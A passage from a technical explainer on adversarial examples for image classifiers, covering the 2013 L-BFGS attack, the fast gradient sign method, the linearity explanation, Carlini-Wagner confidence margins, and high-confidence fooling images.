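$$g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.3 .$$

The score at $x$ is $0.6+1.2-2.3=-0.5$, so the classifier gives the negative label, and the attacker wants the positive one. The weight vector $(3,4)$ has length 5, so the boundary is $0.5/5=0.1$ away. Moving 0.1 in the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$ leads to $(0.26,\,0.38)$, where the score is exactly 0. This is the smallest change that reaches the boundary, and the penalty method should find it.

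Suppose the model turns its score into a probability with the sigmoid function, so that the positive label has probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The cross-entropy loss for the positive label is then $\ln(1+e^{-g})$. The best direction is still $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and a step of length $t$ raises the score to $-0.5+5t$. The attacker has to minimise

$$c\,t + \ln\left(1+e^{\,0.5-5t}\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

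$$c = \frac{5}{1+e^{g}}, \qquad\text{so the positive label has probability}\quad 1-\frac{c}{5}.$$

The weight on distance, $c$, therefore determines the classifier's confidence in the result. The classifier chooses the positive label when its probability exceeds 50%, which happens when $c$ is below 2.5.

| $c$ | Length of the change | Probability of the positive label | Does the label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
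| 4 | 0 | 38% | no |
| 3 | 0.019 | 40% | no |
| 2.5 | 0.100 | 50% | exactly on the boundary |
| 2.4 | 0.116 | 52% | yes |
| 2 | 0.181 | 60% | yes |
| 1 | 0.377 | 80% | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.539 | 90% | yes |
| 0 | 1.063 | 99% | yes |

When $c$ is above about 3.11, the penalty on distance is so large that the best choice is not to move at all. At $c=1$ the label flips with 80% confidence, but the change is almost four times as long as it needs to be. At $c=0$ there is no penalty on distance, and the best point is the corner of the box at $(1,1)$.

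Bisection finds the threshold quickly. The attacker starts with 0.5, which works, and 4, which does not. The midpoint, 2.25, works. The next two trials, 3.125 and 2.6875, fail. The fourth, about 2.47, works with a change of length 0.105, which is within 5% of the true minimum.

The smallest change thus comes from the largest $c$ that still flips the label. This is not peculiar to the example. Let $r_1$ be the best change at price $c_1$, with loss $L_1$, and let $r_2$ be the best change at a higher price $c_2$, with loss $L_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

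$$c_1|r_1|+L_1 \le c_1|r_2|+L_2, \qquad c_2|r_2|+L_2 \le c_2|r_1|+L_1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses gives $(c_2-c_1)\,|r_2|\le(c_2-c_1)\,|r_1|$, so the perturbation found with the larger $c$ is never the longer one. The argument does not require a convex loss, but it does require the solver to find a globally optimal $r$ each time.

The 2013 paper, however, says that the line search looks for "the minimum $c>0$" that produces the wrong label. Read literally, this cannot be right, because every positive value below 2.5 produces the wrong label in the example, so there is no minimum. An attacker who kept lowering $c$ would end up near the corner of the box, with the longest change in the table and 99% confidence, which would be close to the opposite of the stated aim.

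The most likely explanation is a mistake about which term the constant multiplies. If $c$ multiplies the loss instead of the distance, the attacker wants the smallest value that works, which in the example is just above $1/2.5$, or 0.4. Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the loss in their own attack and found that the smallest value that works is often the best choice. When they restate the 2013 method, they keep $c$ on the distance but say only that the search looks for the value that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance. The formal problem in the 2013 paper and the tiny changes it reports are also consistent with that goal.

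### Ostriches and cars

The best-known demonstration used AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly and searched for the nearest image that it would classify as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". AlexNet classified all the altered images as ostriches. The paper prints each one next to its original, and the two look alike to a person. Between them is a picture of the difference, magnified tenfold and centred on mid-grey to make it visible.

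The average RMS distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The researchers state that they chose the examples strictly at random and did not select among the results afterwards. Otherwise, a handful of striking pictures could have come from a few unusually fragile images. The search succeeded on every image they tried, but they do not say how many ImageNet photographs they tried beyond the 64.

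The second demonstration used QuocNet, a network with about a billion learnable parameters that had learned from roughly 10 million unlabelled images taken from YouTube videos. Szegedy and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its last layer to decide whether a picture showed a car. They then altered randomly chosen pictures of cars so that the classifier no longer recognised the cars. A network that had learned its features without labels could therefore have the same weakness. There is less evidence than for AlexNet, because the paper shows pictures and the changes made to them but gives no average distortion.

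Neither demonstration reports the network's confidence in its wrong answers. An exact solution would lie on the decision boundary, where the probability of "ostrich" could be well below 50%. An approximate search might have stopped some way past the boundary. The paper does not show which happened, so it does not establish that AlexNet assigned a high probability to "ostrich".

Some descriptions of the method suggest that it makes the wrong label as probable as possible. The paper's abstract says that the researchers found the perturbations by "maximizing the network's prediction error", and Goodfellow later wrote that they changed each image to maximise the probability of a specific class. Both descriptions fit the loss term, which raises the wrong label's probability, but they omit the distance term and the search over $c$, which limit that increase to the minimum needed.

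The experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) covered linear classifiers and several small networks, but no convolutional ones. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not yet have those results, but say their first trials with AlexNet gave them reason to expect similar behaviour.

It is also unclear whether the altered photographs would still have fooled AlexNet once saved as ordinary image files. The solver treats brightness as continuous, but saving rounds it to 8-bit steps. When the typical change is under two steps, rounding removes some changes and enlarges others. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding slightly weakens an attack and that early work largely ignored it. The 2013 paper does not discuss rounding, but it is probably not a serious obstacle, because Carlini and Wagner could repair their own attacks by adjusting one pixel at a time.

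### Cost and local minima

The method is slow because every step of the solver needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, each value of $c$ needs many steps, and each combination of image and target label needs several values of $c$. Szegedy and colleagues give no running times. The attack that Carlini and Wagner built in 2016 gives some idea of the scale, although it uses a different solver. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of the constant with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, though the solver usually came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues agree that L-BFGS finds adversarial examples reliably, but say that it needed too much computation at the time to be practical for training networks on them.

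The search can also miss the closest example. A convex function has a single valley, so a solver that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. The loss of a deep network, as a function of the image, can have many valleys, and L-BFGS may not settle in the deepest. Szegedy and colleagues say that their method would be exact for a convex loss and is an approximation for neural networks. With more than two classes, it can be slightly off even for a convex loss. Minimizing cross-entropy favors lowering the probability of every label other than the target, including unlikely ones, and this can pull the search slightly away from the shortest path.

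These weaknesses affect only the reported distances. A reported distortion of 0.0065 means that a misleading image lies at least that close, and a better search might find a closer one. The finding that close adversarial examples exist still holds, because anyone can check an altered image by running the network on it.

Carlini and Wagner report that a later attack, DeepFool, finds adversarial examples closer to the originals than the 2013 L-BFGS attack does. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats. Its advantage may come partly from being untargeted, since it can accept whichever wrong label is nearest, while the 2013 attack had to reach a label chosen in advance. Carlini and Wagner also compared seven loss functions for targeted attacks on MNIST, using the same solver for all of them. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its examples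 were about a quarter further from the originals than those from the best alternative, which compares the logits directly.

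## Why many tiny changes add up to a large one

The 2013 paper showed that adversarial examples exist but did little to explain them. Szegedy and colleagues described them as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. A model that just adds up weighted pixel values will have adversarial examples if its input has enough pixels, and they argued that deep networks behave enough like such a model to have them too.

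### A weighted sum with 784 terms

The argument starts from the fact that an 8-bit image file cannot record a difference smaller than 1/255. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same label to two images if no value differs by more than that. Goodfellow and colleagues express this as a limit on the L-infinity norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$. Strictly, this premise covers only changes too small to save in a file, but their experiments use much larger ones. On MNIST they use $\epsilon = 0.25$, or about 64 brightness steps, and defend that choice by noting that people can still read the digits.

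The next premise is that the score is linear. If $g(x) = w\cdot x + b$, a perturbation changes it by

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) = w\cdot\delta = \sum_i w_i\delta_i .$$

Each pixel contributes its own term and has its own limit, so the attacker can deal with the pixels one at a time. To raise the score, she brightens a pixel by $\epsilon$ if its weight is positive and darkens it by $\epsilon$ if its weight is negative:

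$$\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

No other perturbation within the limit raises the score further. (The 2014 paper omits the $\epsilon$ and gives the best choice as $\text{sign}(w)$. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, restore it when they restate the argument before disputing it.) With $n$ pixels and a mean absolute weight of $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. Adding pixels increases this total, but the largest change to any one pixel is still $\epsilon$.

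Suppose a logistic regression model, which applies a sigmoid to a linear score, classifies MNIST images. Each of its 784 weights is either 0.05 or −0.05, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The attack raises the logit by at most $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ per pixel, which adds up to $784 \times 0.005 = 3.92$ over the whole image. If the logit starts at −2, it rises to 1.92, and the probability of the positive class rises from 12% to 87%.

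This assumes that every pixel can change in the direction the attack requires. Most values in an MNIST digit are already close to 0 or 1, so if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, roughly half of the changes would leave the valid range. The other half would bring the score only to −0.04, just short of the boundary, and the attacker would need an $\epsilon$ of about 0.103. A photograph has more values in the middle of the range, so fewer changes would leave it.

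The table shows how the effect grows with the number of values when each value changes by one 8-bit step and every weight still has a size of 0.05.

| Image | Values | Change in score, signs matched to the weights | Typical change, random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.60 | 0.011 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 29.5 | 0.076 | 388 |

The third column is based on the assumption that the weights do not shrink as images grow, but a model with more inputs may well learn smaller weights. If their size fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the change for ImageNet would still be large, at 2.1 instead of 29.5. If it fell in proportion to $1/n$, the change would be the same for all three. The last column does not depend on the size of the weights.

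Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds only to the part of an image that lines up with its weights, even if that part is faint and the rest of the image is strong.

### Random noise of the same size

Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to move its value up or down by 0.1. Each pixel still changes the logit by 0.005, but about half of these changes are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The total change in the logit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 = 0.005\times\sqrt{784} = 0.14$. The probability of the positive class typically stays between 10% and 14%.

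The matched change is therefore 28 times as large as the typical random one, and 28 is the square root of 784. In general, $n$ terms of equal size add up to $n$ times one term if they have the same sign, but only about $\sqrt{n}$ times one term if their signs are random. For a typical draw of noise to move this logit by 2, every pixel would have to change by 1.43, which is more than the range from black to white.

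The 2013 paper had already measured a gap between the effects of adversarial distortion and random noise. Adversarial distortion with an average RMS of 0.058 made a small network with two hidden layers misclassify every image in the MNIST training set. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. At a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the network's accuracy was still 51%.

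Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a general version for linear classifiers with two classes. They compare two lengths, both in the L2 norm and both averaged over images. The first, $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The second, $\rho_{\text{rand}}$, is the greatest length at which a perturbation in a random direction still changes the label with probability no higher than $p$. For any $p$ below 1/12 and $d$ input values,

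$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/p)}}\;\rho_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \rho_{\text{rand}} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-12p}}\;\rho_{\text{adv}} .$$

The lower bound is always at least $\rho_{\text{adv}}$. With $p = 0.01$ and 784 pixels, random noise must be about 9 to 30 times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

Their measurements fall inside these bounds. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to a length of 1. The average adversarial perturbation had a length of 0.08, while random noise could reach 0.97, about 12 times as long. For CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the lengths were 0.04 and 0.94, a factor of about 23. Nonlinear support vector machines with polynomial kernels showed gaps of similar size.

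When the limit applies to each pixel instead of to the perturbation's total length, the gap also depends on the relative sizes of the model's weights. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, show that the gap is then proportional to $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$. For 784 pixels, this ratio reaches 28 only if all the weights are equal in size, as in the example above. For random weights it is about 22. For a classifier that uses only one pixel it is 1, because an attacker gains nothing by changing the others.

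None of these theorems requires the whole model to be linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the square-root law to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. They also considered an attacker who can use any combination of $m$ randomly chosen directions, but no others. The smallest perturbation that works is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as it would be with all $d$ directions available, so an attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a change about ten times as long. They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and on two much deeper ImageNet networks from the VGG family. With 1% to 25% of the directions available, the measured factor averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

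That experiment did not test purely random noise, where $m = 1$ and the theorem needs an even flatter boundary. Franceschi and colleagues tested this case on 200 ImageNet photographs with the network VGG-19. Their theory requires only that the boundary near each image lie between two parallel planes, and its estimates closely matched the amount of noise the network could tolerate. They applied the same theory to rounding, which acts much like random noise. Most photographs kept their label when stored with as few as 3 bits per value, although the rounding visibly degraded them.

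The square-root law explains why noise is so much less harmful than an attack. But it gives only a ratio, so it does not explain why the distance to the boundary is small. The argument from summed weights is meant to explain this, though it needs a further step for a deep network.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but it has an input gradient at every image. Write $J(x,y)$ for the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$. For a small enough perturbation, the loss is close to a linear function:

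$$J(x+\delta,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \nabla_x J(x,y)\cdot\delta .$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$, and it is the same kind of sum as before, with the gradient in place of $w$. The best perturbation under the limit is therefore

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, far fewer than the 2013 attack. In one demonstration, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.007$ changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. The researchers equate this $\epsilon$ to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the network's input scale.

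FGSM changes each pixel by the full $\epsilon$, whether its gradient is tiny or large. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the RMS distortion can reach 0.25, about four times the average that the 2013 attack needed for the network described above. FGSM's success at a given $\epsilon$ is therefore a poor measure of how close the nearest adversarial example is.

For logistic regression the method is exact. With labels $y=\pm1$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-y g(x)})$ and its gradient is

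$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{y}{1+e^{\,y g(x)}}\;w .$$

The fraction changes in size as the image changes but never changes sign, so the gradient has the same pattern of signs everywhere. The loss therefore keeps rising until the image reaches the corner of the permitted region that FGSM picks. In a test on 3s and 7s, moving images to that corner raised a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. To a person, the pattern of signs looks unrelated to 3s or 7s.

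FGSM is inexact even for a linear model with ten classes, because the gradient mixes ten weight vectors in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, and these shift as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues note that usually no single perturbation lines up with every class's weights. In a deep network, the slopes of the individual logits change too. The gain that FGSM predicts is proportional to $\epsilon$, while the error from smooth curvature grows roughly with $\epsilon^2$, so halving the step halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to about a quarter. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), which uses FGSM in training language models, states that the step approaches the true maximum when $\epsilon$ is small or the curvature is modest.

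With a larger $\epsilon$, one full step can overshoot a peak in the loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) criticizes FGSM for always moving by a fixed amount, which leaves much of the permitted region unexplored. Attacks are stronger when they take several shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) points out that if the loss is convex throughout the region, the worst point lies on the region's edge. That point still may not be the corner that FGSM chooses.

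### How linear is a deep network?

The premise most open to doubt is that a deep network stays close to linear over the distance an attack covers. Goodfellow and colleagues argue for it partly from how networks are designed. Engineers prefer nearly linear components, such as ReLU units and maxout units (which output the largest of several weighted sums), because they are easier to train. Even sigmoid networks are usually tuned so that their units operate mostly on the straighter middle part of the sigmoid.

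"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also treats the success of FGSM on a wide variety of models as evidence for linearity, since a method derived from linearity would otherwise have little reason to work. This is suggestive, but FGSM can succeed without linearity. It only needs the loss to be high enough at the end of the step, even if the loss changes nonlinearly along the way.

In their most direct test, they took an MNIST image of a 4, computed the FGSM direction for a maxout network, and measured the logits as they varied $\epsilon$ through a wide range of positive and negative values. Plotted against $\epsilon$, each class's logit formed a few long, straight segments. The network gave the correct answer only when $\epsilon$ was close to zero, and wrong labels persisted over wide ranges beyond that. The label did not return to "4" as $\epsilon$ grew, which it should have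 done if adversarial examples occurred only in isolated pockets. The direction of the perturbation seems to matter more than its exact endpoint, which would also explain why an attack as crude as FGSM finds so many errors.

However, the plot shows only one image and one network, and a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. Some of the plotted range also lies far beyond any small perturbation. The argument requires the slope to change little between the original image and the edge of the permitted region, and long straight stretches further out do not establish that.

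Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) have since proved the premise for two-layer networks with random weights, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. For inputs with $d$ values and a length of $\sqrt{d}$, with high probability the network's score is at most about 1 in size and its gradient has a length of about 1. If the activation function is smooth, moving the input by one unit changes the gradient by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the gradient is almost constant over any distance much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. With a score and slope of about 1, a step of roughly constant length therefore changes the score's sign. For an image with 784 pixels and a length of 28, that step has a length of 1, give or take a constant factor.

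Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer that is not exponentially wide, and they give a separate argument for ReLU. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and extended the result to networks with many layers. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction. Both results apply to untrained networks and use a step along the gradient itself instead of its signs.

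Trained networks are not always close to linear along the directions that attacks use. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that their slope changes more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Bubeck and colleagues also point to networks trained on FGSM examples, which partly resist a single gradient step but still fail against several smaller ones. The extra steps would gain almost nothing if the loss of these networks were close to linear over that distance.

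## What a high-confidence mistake is, and which attacks seek it

The gradient gives an attacker a direction, but how far to go depends on what the attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label $t$. Biggio and colleagues had instead fixed the size of the perturbation and pushed a detector's score as far as it would go. The same aim, applied to the probability $F(x)_t$ that a classifier gives to $t$, defines a maximum-confidence attack. With $C(x)$ for the label the model chooses, the two problems are

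$$\text{minimum distance:}\quad \min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,$$

$$\text{maximum confidence:}\quad \max_\delta\ F(x+\delta)_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon,$$

and in both, $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image.

### The closest example is barely wrong

An exact solution to the minimum-distance problem must lie on the decision boundary, where $t$ ties with another label and so has at most 50% confidence. If $t$ had a clear lead over every other label, moving the image slightly towards the original would shorten the perturbation while keeping the label $t$ and every pixel valid, so the image would not be the closest one.

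On the two-value classifier used earlier to explain the 2013 method, a minimum-distance attack stops at the boundary, 0.1 from the original point. A maximum-confidence attack with a limit of 0.3 moves the full 0.3 and reaches 73% confidence in the wrong class. With a limit of 0.7, it reaches 95%.

In that example, both attacks move the input along the same line because the classifier is linear and has only two classes. With many classes and curved boundaries, the attacks may lead to different labels. For a photograph of one breed of dog, the nearest label may be another breed, but the probability may remain split between the two breeds for some distance past the boundary. A less similar label might be further away and still be predicted with higher confidence within the perturbation limit.

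Biggio and colleagues preferred high-confidence mistakes because a defender can catch a file that barely evades the detector by moving the threshold. If the detector blocks everything above 0 and a malicious file scores −0.01, lowering the threshold to −0.05 catches the file, with perhaps a few more false alarms. A file that scores −2 is much harder to catch this way, because many legitimate files probably score higher than that and would be blocked too.

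An image classifier with ten labels has no single threshold to move, but its owner could refuse to act on any answer with less than, say, 60% confidence. That rule would catch every exact minimum-distance example, along with any ordinary image that the classifier labels with less than 60% confidence. It would catch other adversarial examples only if the attacker couldn't raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label to 60%.

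### Confidence under the fast gradient sign method

Within a year, researchers working on deep networks were considering confidence again. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial examples in their abstract as inputs that make a model give "an incorrect answer with high confidence", and they report average confidence alongside error rates. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fixes the size of the perturbation, as a maximum-confidence attack does, but it raises the loss for the correct label, which depends only on that label's probability. With two classes, this is equivalent to raising confidence in the wrong label, but with more classes it is not. If an attack on a ten-class model lowers the correct label's probability to 1%, the loss is 4.6 whether the other 99% goes to one wrong label or is spread over nine of them at 11% each.

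In practice, most of the probability went to one wrong label. The table gives their results on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, with confidence averaged over the mistakes only.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network, trained with random noise of ±0.25 per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
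| Maxout network, trained on FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Shallow radial-basis network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

How often a model is wrong and how confident it is when wrong are clearly separate matters. The linear classifier got almost everything wrong but was less confident about it than the maxout network, which still classified about a tenth of the images correctly. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 made errors on 87.15% of attacked images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (The $\epsilon$ there was 0.1, on a rescaled version of the images, so it is not directly comparable with the MNIST limit.)

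Adversarial training, here meaning training on FGSM examples regenerated against the current network, cut the error rate by four fifths, but the remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. A network can therefore become much harder to fool and still be highly confident in the mistakes it makes. The drop from 97.6% does not show how much training lowered confidence on any given image, because the 81.4% average covers a different and much smaller set of images.

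The radial-basis network's 1.2% confidence is not on the same scale as the other rows. A softmax over ten classes gives its top label at least 10%, so this figure must come from outputs that need not add up to 1, which fits the bell-shaped formula given earlier for such networks. The drop in confidence is still real, since the network's confidence on unaltered test images was 60.6%. The researchers call such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. However, more than half of the labels were still wrong, and a user who sees only the label gets no benefit from the low confidence.

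The most familiar example of a confident mistake involves a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and after the FGSM step it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3%. This is a single picture chosen as a demonstration, and Goodfellow and colleagues give no average for ImageNet.

A larger $\epsilon$ does not always produce a more confident mistake. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports the confidence of every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM. The probability of the correct label fell as $\epsilon$ increased. At large enough $\epsilon$, confidence in whichever label the network predicted also fell, perhaps because a single large step can overshoot.

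FGSM can also be used to find a small perturbation instead of a confident mistake. When Carlini and Wagner compared attacks by distance, they searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which FGSM still produced the chosen label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the same procedure and notes that it may not find the least visible change, because it searches in only one direction. The same attack can therefore produce examples with high or low confidence, depending on when the attacker stops.

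### Setting the margin with κ

Carlini and Wagner's own attack lets the attacker choose a level of confidence in advance. It minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where the second term compares logits, written $Z$:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right).$$

The inner difference is the highest rival logit minus the target's logit. It is positive while the target is behind, zero on the boundary and negative once the target leads. $f$ falls as the lead grows, until the lead reaches $\kappa$. $f$ then stays at $-\kappa$, so moving further would only lengthen the perturbation. When the search works as intended, it finds the closest image on which the target leads every other label by $\kappa$.

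This is still a minimum-distance attack, but the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification by a chosen margin, $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ for their main attacks, so the very small distortions they report are for images that are only just misclassified. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also notes that the default setting generally gives examples close to the decision boundary, while high-confidence examples generally lie further away.

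A lead of exactly $\kappa$ does not fix the probability, because that also depends on the labels below the runner-up. The probability is highest when there is one serious rival and lowest when all the rivals tie. For $K$ classes,

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}} \;\le\; F(x')_t \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa}} .$$

| Lead $\kappa$ | Confidence, 10 classes | Confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
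| 0 | 10% to 50% | 0.1% to 50% |
| 2 | 45% to 88% | 0.7% to 88% |
| 5 | 94.3% to 99.3% | 12.9% to 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% to 99.995% | 95.7% to 99.995% |
| 20 | above 99.999% | above 99.999% |

With ten classes, a lead of 10 in logits already brings the probability close to 100%. The lead can keep growing after that, so Carlini and Wagner could raise $\kappa$ as far as 40 on MNIST to test whether more strongly misclassified images more often fool a second network.

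High confidence may not need a much longer perturbation. Carlini and Wagner gradually blended the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 into their adversarial versions. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along the way (correlation above 0.9), so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and climbs steeply near the boundary. Suppose the target class starts 10 logits behind and gains at a constant rate. A perturbation 50% longer than the one that reaches the boundary would then put it 5 logits ahead, which gives at least 94% confidence with ten classes. However, they measured only as far as the adversarial image, so the trend may not continue beyond it.

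Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 would raise its confidence in nearly every answer to almost 100% without changing any image's distance from the decision boundary.

A network's confidence, such as "99% confident", is little guide to how far an image is from the boundary unless one also knows how quickly that network's logits change. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, is an example. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, then removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled with $T=100$. The distilled network's probabilities were so extreme that the computer often rounded the small ones to zero. Yet when they varied $T$ from 1 to 100, they found no relationship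 between $T$ and the average distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find.

### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

If high confidence does not require a large distance from the boundary, it does not require a recognisable picture either. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the original image from the problem altogether. They looked for any picture at all to which a network gives a chosen label with high probability:

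$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^n}\ F(x)_t .$$

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which changes pictures at random and keeps, for each label, the picture to which the classifier has given the highest probability so far. In one version, each pixel changes independently, and the results look like television static. In the other, a small formula-generating network produces the whole picture, and the results tend to have symmetry and repeated patterns.

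On MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with pictures that look nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, static-like pictures reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although they reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Patterned pictures reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as natural photographs. The well-known claim that networks classify unrecognisable pictures with 99.99% confidence therefore describes typical results on MNIST but only the more successful cases on ImageNet.

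Some of the patterned pictures have a visible connection to their labels. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable pictures, and found that people can often see the connection once they know the label. The pictures contain features that distinguish a class from the others, without the rest of the object. Cats and dogs gave the lowest scores. The researchers suggest one possible explanation: a feature of one breed also raises the probability of similar breeds, and softmax then divides the probability among them.

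The researchers also tried to make the network resist fooling images by adding them to the training set as a separate class. On MNIST, evolution still produced new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that a network can tell these patterns from photographs more easily than from digits.

These pictures have no true class to preserve and no original from which to measure a perturbation, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far. Goodfellow and colleagues call them "rubbish class" examples and showed that they can be found without an evolutionary algorithm. They generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel, and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network made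 errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression, which is a linear model, made errors on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%. The radial-basis network made no errors.

Replacing the maxout network's softmax with ten separate sigmoid outputs reduced its error rate to 68%. Sigmoid outputs can all be low at once, whereas softmax outputs must add up to 100%. The softmax version labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s.

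However, only about a third of values drawn from the MNIST noise distribution in this test lie between 0 and 1, so the inputs were not valid images. Part of the error rate may come from these out-of-range pixel values.

### What softmax measures far from the training data

Training with cross-entropy pushes a network's softmax output towards the probability of each label given the image. That gives the output a meaning on images like those in the training set, but the training data place hardly any constraint on it elsewhere. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what happens there. Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so beyond some distance the scaled input stays within a single piece. The logit of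 class $i$ is then $\alpha\, v_i\cdot x + a_i$, where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are constants for that piece. If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_i\cdot x$,

$$F(\alpha x)_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne k} e^{\,\alpha (v_i-v_k)\cdot x\,+\,a_i-a_k}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \quad\text{as } \alpha\to\infty .$$

Every exponent contains a negative number multiplied by $\alpha$, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows. With two classes, a lead of 0.5 gives 62% confidence. If the constants $a_i$ are equal, multiplying the input by ten raises the lead to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, although the input contains no new evidence for either class. The theorem covers almost every direction and requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the outer pieces.

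Radial-basis networks, by contrast, have low confidence on inputs far from the training data. Their logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on training examples, so all the logits approach zero far from those examples. Softmax then gives each of $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$, or 10% for the ten digits. ReLU networks do not have this low confidence by default.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on valid images too. They made noise images from shuffled or random pixels, which they blurred and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For "attacked noise", they changed each pixel of these images by up to 0.3 to raise the network's confidence. For "attacked test images", they used 80 small gradient steps, with a limit of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other datasets, including SVHN (photographs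 of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes).

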